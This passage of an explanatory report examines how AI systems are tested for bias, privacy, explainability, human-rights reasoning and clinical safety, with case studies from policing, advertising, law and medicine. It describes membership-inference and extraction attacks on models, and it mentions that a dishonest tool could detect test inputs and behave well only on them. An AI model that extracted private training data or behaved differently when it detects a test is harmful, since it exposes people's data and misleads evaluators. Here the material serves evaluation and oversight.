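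The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. This may prevent many wrongful investigations, but the laboratory did not test how many false matches these checks miss, or whether they miss them equally often for each group. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp, unlike much CCTV, and a database a hundred times larger offers many more chances of a false match.

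After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing. Cognitec told Biometric Update that newer versions of its software had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Police were still using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available.

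The laboratory also tested the Idemia algorithm, which found every correct match and made no false ones in any group within a certain range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In its *Summary* (2025) of that test, the Home Office promises to monitor the new service in use and change the settings if necessary.

In March, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) evaluated a live facial recognition system made by Corsight, using the same method and dataset as in 2023. This makes the two live systems easier to compare, but the new test is also limited by its group of about 400 volunteers. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that two studies found that its live system performed at a high level. The force does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, because it chooses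 the people on them from crime data and intelligence. But the make-up of a watchlist can affect who gets false matches, so the force would need those demographics to apply laboratory results to its own operations.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's advertising system decides which users see an ad, even if the advertiser has not chosen an audience by sex. Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, tested whether this produces a gender gap by buying ads that linked to real job vacancies and checking the breakdown of viewers that Facebook gives advertisers. In its 2021 UK test, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

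Global Witness repeated the test in six countries for *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It asked Facebook only to show the ads to adults who lived in or had recently been in the country, and chose the setting that favours users likely to click on the link. The French and Dutch ads ran for two days at a time. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanics' jobs. If equal numbers of French women and men used Facebook, a man was almost 16 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanics' ad. The pattern was not the same in every country, and in India women made up only 39% of the audience for a psychologist job ad, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* summary of the complaints.

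Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that Meta, which owns Facebook, had not disproved it. Meta accepted that its algorithm could use data on gender but did not show that it did so without reinforcing stereotypes, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, according to the complainants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*.

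France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond. Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Neither body can force Meta to change the algorithm.

Meta told the French body that its algorithm shows ads to the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. It also stresses that employers cannot target job ads by gender. The comparison is partly fair, because an ad that nobody wants to click on helps neither the employer nor the user. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman who never sees a vacancy on Facebook does not know that she missed it. And if the algorithm learns from past clicks, it may treat the effects of old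 stereotypes as each woman's own preferences.

Meta could also test whether relevance explains the gap by showing mechanics' ads to equal numbers of women and men for a few days and comparing how many click and apply. If women who see the ads respond about as often as men, relevance does not explain the gap. If they respond much less often, Meta would have a better argument, but it would still have to show that such an uneven audience is necessary.

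Global Witness could not run this experiment, and its results do not show how many interested women missed a vacancy or which part of the system caused the gap. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes an independent audit that came closer to isolating the cause. The researchers compared ads for jobs that required similar qualifications but employed different proportions of women, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. Facebook still showed the ads to different proportions of women and men, so differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain that result.

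### Why discrimination is easier to detect than to rule out

Of the three cases, only Facebook's led to findings that a system had discriminated against a protected group. A few ads were enough to support those findings, because an audience that is 94% male is hard to attribute to chance or the choice of metric, and because the law then required Meta to justify the gap. The Cognitec test and Amsterdam's pilot revealed disparities, which are evidence of discrimination but do not establish whether it was unlawful.

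The NEC and Idemia tests offer the best support for a positive claim. They are good evidence that the versions tested, at the right settings and with good pictures, make few false matches in any of the groups tested. They do not show that the police use face recognition without discriminating, which also depends on whom the police put on watchlists, where they place the cameras and how officers treat a match.

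Evidence from one group in one setting is enough to show discrimination, but ruling it out requires considering every group that might be at risk, including those that nobody thought to check, like the parents in Amsterdam. A finding of no discrimination must also hold for people who have not yet applied or walked past the camera. Amsterdam had equalised its chosen metric between Western and non-Western applicants on past data, but new disparities appeared within months of live use.

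How testers define success can also make the absence of discrimination look easier to prove than it is. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software made false matches in 1.2% of searches for black women and none for white people, and the laboratory considered the variation too small to be significant. That would not be enough under the draft EU standard on bias, which requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable.

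At a match threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software made no false matches for the 60 black women in the test. By the rule of thumb for zero harms, up to about 5% of black women could still get a false match in similar searches. The hundreds of searches do not lower that limit much, because many used different photographs of the same women. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the laboratory would need to test about 3,000 black women and again find no false matches.

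## Testing for privacy, explanation and rights without an agreed measure

Testers can check for discrimination by comparing rates between groups, but most other rights have no agreed measure. Of these, privacy has the strongest evidence, because one part of it can be guaranteed mathematically. Explanations of decisions are harder to test, though testers can check some of them against the system. The best evidence for free expression, the presumption of innocence, effective remedy and dignity usually comes from individual cases.

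### A guarantee for part of privacy

Suppose the firm trained its CV tool on 100,000 past applications, including one from a woman who mentioned a serious illness. Differential privacy limits how much her data can affect what anyone learns from the tool. A procedure *M*, such as training a model, has this property if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results *S*:

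P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The procedure has to involve chance, usually through added noise. For example, suppose people who are asked whether they are ill answer truthfully three times out of four and lie otherwise. An ill person is then three times as likely as a healthy one to say "yes", so e^ε is 3 and ε (epsilon) is about 1.1.

At an epsilon of 1, including the woman's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At 8, the factor is about 3,000. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her application was in the data could become at most 73% sure in the first case, but 99.97% sure in the second. (Many practical versions also add a small term to the right-hand side, which lets rare results exceed the limit.)

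The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one using a method not yet invented, but it covers only what the inequality states. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) warns of "privacy hazards" that arise when developers implement the mathematics. A buyer should ask for the value of epsilon and what counts as one person's data. If an epsilon of 1 covers a single application and the woman applied five times, the factor for her is e^5, or about 150.

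Noise can also hide discrimination. Suppose the council interviews 8 applicants from a small minority and publishes that number with an epsilon of 0.1. With the standard method, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the published figure was off by more than 10. The same error would hardly matter for a majority group with hundreds of interviews.

Differential privacy adds noise during training, but it does not make it lawful to collect the data in the first place. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set three conditions for companies that rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for scraping personal data. The interest must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not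 outweigh it.

The guarantee also does not prevent harmful inferences about people outside the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a bank that learns from anonymised loan records which kinds of customers tend to default, then rates a new applicant as high-risk. The records can still count as anonymous, since she was never in them, but the bank may refuse her a loan based on the inference.

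### Attacking a model to see what it leaks

A developer that cannot offer such a guarantee can test its model by attacking it. In a membership inference test, the tester tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to fit training records more closely than new ones, so the tester compares the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar new records. Membership alone can reveal private information, such as a person's HIV status if a clinic trained the model only on patients with HIV. In an extraction test, the tester tries to recover training data from the model, for instance by giving a language model the first half of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest.

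Average accuracy is a poor way to report the results. Suppose an attack on 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who were not flags 20 of the first group and none of the second. It classifies 51% of the 2,000 people correctly, barely better than chance, yet everyone it flags was in the data. A useful report therefore states how many people in the data the attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no one.

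Differential privacy limits the share of a dataset's members that an attack can find. At an epsilon of 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can find at most 0.27% of members. At an epsilon of 8, the limit rises to nearly all members, though real attacks usually find far fewer. The guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack proves that at least some leakage occurs.

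A failed attack proves much less, because a better method or more background knowledge might succeed. Even the same attack might succeed on people outside the sample. If a tester fails to extract anything about 1,000 people chosen at random from a million, the rule of thumb for zero harms still allows a success rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3,000 people.

Successful attacks can be hard to interpret too. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), whom the EDPB cites, make this point in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To know how often an attack wrongly indicates that data was used in training, the tester needs a comparable model trained without that data, and nobody has one for the largest models.

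These tests matter legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it stores parameters instead of records. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not, must be "insignificant". This must be true for each person whose data were used in training, not just on average. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

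The opinion sets no maximum error rate. If a model withstands well-known attacks, the opinion treats this as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It tells authorities to examine the design as well, including how the developer chose its sources and whether it used differential privacy. A model open to the public may need greater resistance to attacks than a model that only employees can use. An authority that cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

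The 2026 anonymisation guidelines add a more precise test. Data pass if they contain no unique records, cannot be linked to other data about the same person, and allow no specific and meaningful inference about anyone. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis but may still be anonymous. The consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

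If the tester cannot trace the source of an inference, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once with the person's records and once without. An inference that works equally well both times does not depend on that person's records. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, which here is made for one person at a time. The test would be feasible for a small CV tool but very expensive for a large language model. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, so a developer would have to repeat its tests.

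### What the Court requires of an explanation

The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have made these rights more concrete.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan, and banks use them to decide whom to lend to. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarises the first ruling, that a score is itself an automated decision if the agency's clients give it a "determining role". The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to the bank. By the same reasoning, the CV tool probably makes a decision about every applicant in the bottom half, since no recruiter reads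 their applications.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be appropriate. If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

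The words "actually applied" matter because the firm's information did not match the outcome. The firm disclosed a score showing very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, according to the judgment on the legal database BAILII. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the firm has to explain this discrepancy.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for more, including the formula, the value assigned to each fact about the woman, and other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, the woman could have checked the explanation herself. Under the CJEU's approach, she gets an explanation that is easier to understand, but she may depend on an authority to find out whether it is true.

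### Whether explanations are faithful and useful

A tool that adds points for each qualification is easy to explain. For more complex models, developers often use separate software to produce an explanation afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an application, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. But slightly different inputs can produce different explanations for the same prediction.

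SHAP divides the score among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose a CV gets 40 points with neither a local diploma nor five years' experience, 50 with only the diploma, 60 with only the experience and 90 with both. The diploma adds 10 points if SHAP counts it first and 30 if SHAP counts it second, so SHAP gives it the average, 20. The experience gets 30 in the same way. The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant with both who reads "diploma: 20 points" might expect her score to fall by 20 without the diploma, when it would fall by 30.

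A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as two more years of experience. This is close to what the CJEU suggested, and anyone with access to the tool can check the explanation by submitting the changed CV. However, several different changes might have reversed the decision. If removing a period of parental leave would also have got the applicant selected, the firm can mention only the experience.

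An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its result. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) measures faithfulness in two ways. Sufficiency is whether the words that the explanation ranks highest are enough to reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness is whether the explanation has found all the words that matter. Testers check this by hiding words and seeing how the prediction changes. If an explanation attributes a rejection to a lack of Excel skills, but adding those skills barely changes the score, the explanation is flawed.

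Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because a CV with half its words missing is unlike anything the tool normally processes. A dishonest provider could also build a tool that detects artificial CVs and behaves well on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore concludes that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness proves only that someone generated the explanation.

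*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that these methods cannot support a real challenge to a decision because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation built by a different system. This seems right for LIME, and for SHAP wherever the software has to estimate the values. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because the tool itself shows whether the change alters the decision. The paper also repeats a 2017 criticism that legal rights to explanation do not require faithfulness. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment has since answered part of that criticism by requiring an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

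*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes keeping the existing methods and adding a card, backed by mathematical guarantees, that helps people interpret the output. It gives two worked examples, one for loan decisions and one for medical diagnoses.

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. Dun & Bradstreet told its customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which would not have helped her find a mistake even if it was true. To test whether an explanation helps, the council could give volunteers a rejection based on a planted error, such as a degree recorded as missing. Half of them would also receive the explanation. If both groups found the error equally often, the explanation would be of little use for challenging decisions.

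### Asking language models about human rights

Privacy and explanation at least have tests that address them directly. Researchers have tried to cover the other rights, which FRA's interviewees hardly mentioned, by asking chatbots about them. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tests four chatbots with 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Half the questions ask for a yes or no with a 50-word justification. The rest use stories, moral dilemmas and loaded assumptions to draw out reasoning that conflicts with a right.

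The two researchers who wrote the questions also judged the answers:

| Chatbot | Upholds the right | Partly upholds it | Undermines it | No usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Grok | 45.4% | 12.5% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Gemini | 48.8% | 15.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Fanar (Qatar) | 50.3% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

Fanar undermined rights in 11.7% of the answers it gave, a slightly higher share than ChatGPT's. Its overall rate appears to be the lowest because a filter blocked many of its answers.

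The two judges checked 270 of each other's ratings and agreed on 82%, so they applied much the same standard, but that standard may differ from the law. One question was whether the state may detain someone who has made credible public death threats but committed no violence. Grok and Gemini said yes, with judicial oversight. Raad and colleagues marked both answers as violations because, in their view, Article 9 of the Declaration forbids detention based on expected conduct. They count this among the models' failures on fair trials and the presumption of innocence. But Article 9 forbids only "arbitrary" detention, death threats are a crime in many countries, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows some detention to prevent an offence. A human rights lawyer could reasonably have marked both answers as correct.

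Raad and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also do not measure how often chatbots undermine rights in ordinary use, because the questions were deliberately provocative. Construct validity is also a problem, since a model could answer every question perfectly and still be part of a welfare system that gives nobody a hearing.

Using AI to judge the answers makes testing cheaper but does not settle which standard to apply. With detailed instructions, an OpenAI model matched the human judges' ratings on 89% of the clear cases. Of the answers that the humans had rated as partly upholding a right, it classed 62% as undermining the right, while the Fanar model classed 9% that way. People also disagree about borderline cases. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), annotators could not agree on whether reluctance to live next to drug addicts was a rights violation or a personal preference.

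Results also vary with the language of the test and the form of the answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,152 computer-generated scenarios in eight languages. The models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, so a good score in English is weak evidence about a service for Hindi speakers. The models also responded differently when choosing a point on a scale than when answering freely.

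*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) relies more on outside experts. It tests whether models can analyse violations of the right to water, from identifying the problem to proposing remedies. The researchers recruited 16 human rights experts to check the material, but so many dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings. The best model scored 58% overall in May 2026.

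Thais and colleagues' results on remedies show how hard it is to agree on a pass mark. Two people rated 40 sets of proposed remedies. When the researchers divided the ratings into "good enough" and "not good enough", agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original ratings had a correlation of 0.42, so the raters had some shared sense of which answers were better but drew the line in different places. The leading models scored 52% to 63% on remedies, but these scores mean little because they depend on a cut-off derived from these ratings.

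Thais and colleagues suggest that such results could support a fundamental rights impact assessment. The results would be relevant if the council wanted a chatbot to help write the assessment. They would not show whether an applicant rejected by a CV tool has a remedy.

### Evidence from files and complaints

Finding out whether people have a remedy requires looking at what happened to them. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, an Austrian court ruled for the customer in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce it, although the firm had provided no further information. She was still trying to have it enforced when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. This is strong evidence that the remedy failed her, but one case does not show how often remedies fail.

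Reviewing randomly chosen files can give a rough estimate of how often people's rights may have been violated. If a welfare office uses a model to flag possible fraud, two lawyers could independently read 60 randomly chosen files of people it flagged and answer the same written questions. They would check whether investigators found evidence beyond the score before stopping the benefits, and whether they told the person what they suspected and waited for a reply. If 12 of the 60 lost their benefits on the score alone, the rate among everyone flagged is probably between 12% and 32%. The lawyers would still have to decide which right this violates. The Charter's presumption of innocence protects people charged with an offence, so for many of the 12 the relevant right may be the right to be heard.

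The council would learn more from its mock complaints if they concerned planted errors. It could ask 20 volunteers to apply, make the tool misread each one's diploma, and have them complain without warning the staff. If staff correct only 5 of the 20 errors, the complaints route clearly does not work, but even if they correct all 20, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The volunteers know that there is an error and where to complain, which real applicants may not. The council should therefore also ask a sample of rejected applicants whether they knew that a tool had scored them and that they could object.

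Free expression is harder to examine because part of the harm leaves no record. A platform can ask independent lawyers to review a random sample of the posts its software removed and count how many were lawful, but it cannot count the posts that people decided not to write because they expected the software to remove them. Interviews can show that some users censor themselves and why, but people who have left the platform are hard to find.

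There may be nothing sensible to count when testing whether a system respects dignity. If a welfare system made disabled people film themselves washing to prove that they need care, a court would look at what the system demanded of them and compare it with earlier cases. Accounts from the people affected would help the court understand the humiliation. A survey in which 95% of users said they felt respected would not refute a complaint from someone in the other 5%.

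## Showing that a medical AI system is safe and works

Hospitals can usually count health outcomes such as deaths, infections and missed cancers, and doctors broadly agree on what these are. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system, as they have done for decades with drugs. Nobody would accept a similar trial of a fundamental right, such as one in which a welfare office gave fair hearings to only a random half of its clients. The evidence is therefore strongest for health, though many medical AI systems still reach patients without a trial.

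### From stored data to randomised trials

Developers usually begin with stored data, which are cheap and come with known diagnoses. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on old mammograms (breast X-rays) of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that did not detect them and the next round. In about 19% of cases, the system gave the earlier image its highest risk score and marked the right spot, and radiologists could see at least faint signs of cancer on review. Because all 429 women had cancer, the study could not show how many healthy women the system would flag. It also could not show whether a radiologist would have believed the system.

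Validation at other sites tests whether a system learned general patterns or only those specific to one hospital. A model might learn that images from a portable scanner usually come from very ill patients, which would make it more accurate at one hospital and less accurate at another.

A prospective study runs the system on new patients as they arrive. It can expose problems that don't show up in tidy stored records, such as a blood result that reaches the computer an hour too late. Hospitals often start by recording the output without showing it to staff. Once staff act on the output, researchers can also study how it affects their decisions. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any image above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist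 had flagged it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading.

A randomised trial adds a fair comparison. If a hospital finds more cancers after installing AI, the cause could be a new scanner or older patients. Assigning patients by chance to care with or without AI makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

A trial also tests doctors and software together, and the software's accuracy does not always carry over to the doctors who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%.

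Follow-up has to catch what trials are too short or too small to find, such as rare injuries, later deaths and changes in how doctors work. Hospitals' reports of device failures are one source of this evidence. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found them in 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain part of the fall.

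Follow-up can also confirm a benefit in ordinary use. In Germany's screening programme, radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI than without, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed.

How much evidence a provider needs depends on what it claims. Stored images may be enough to show that software measures the width of a tumour correctly, but showing that it saves lives requires counting deaths.

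### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

The best example of a system that has passed these tests comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the software scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist read images with a low or intermediate score, and two read images with a high score. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

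Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). The table also includes detection rates and workload from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
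| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to prove a benefit, because some of them might never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis). If the single reader had been missing dangerous cancers, there should have been more interval cancers.

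Under the trial's protocol, AI would count as no worse if the results ruled out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. This margin is in effect a published risk acceptability criterion. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. The result would be inconclusive under a 10% margin, and it does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

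The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of it may come from finding harmless cancers, because the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success. The rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 260 found at screening and 93 interval cancers without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

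An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, so finding them could still be overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

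The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59), but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 10% of the time.

After about 80,000 women, the trial's detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The full trial clearly found an improvement that a smaller one could have missed.

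MASAI is strong evidence that this software, in a programme like Sweden's, can cut the reading work by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers. It is weaker evidence for countries with other scanners or less experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so they could not check whether ethnic groups benefited equally.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, many before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

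In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The team measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

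Epic calculated its sepsis model's accuracy correctly, but in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so some of the warnings came too late to help.

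*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

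Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, addresses the earlier problems with its method and lets each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better in all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUCs were close to Epic's own figures.

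For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold in each health system so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

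The last column matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, so if the excluded patients count as missed, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but it had more false alarms per true case than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

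Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version silently in a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and such patients are usually easy to tell apart from people with sepsis.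 A provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 0.94 or 0.75 for the same model.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital that switches has good evidence that the warnings will be more accurate. But Wong and colleagues did not design their study to find out whether fewer patients die.

### When the target itself is unfair

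Another American algorithm predicted its target well, but the target was the wrong one, so validation at more hospitals might not have exposed the fault. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

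The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the top 5%, for example, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A tester who checked only costs would have found no bias against Black patients.

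When Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness instead, they found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the score for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes. This happened because less spending meant a lower score, and hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible causes of the lower spending include difficulty in reaching care, mistrust and unequal treatment by doctors.

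To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
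| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though all three targets were defensible and the models performed reasonably well on one another's targets. Predicting illness is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

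Human review corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer later worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

This was a failure of construct validity, since cost measured the care people had received, not the care they needed. Testing for this kind of failure requires a measure of need that the developer did not use as the target. The researchers could make the comparison because they had the same people's scores, costs and medical records, which outsiders seldom have.

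### What regulators ask for

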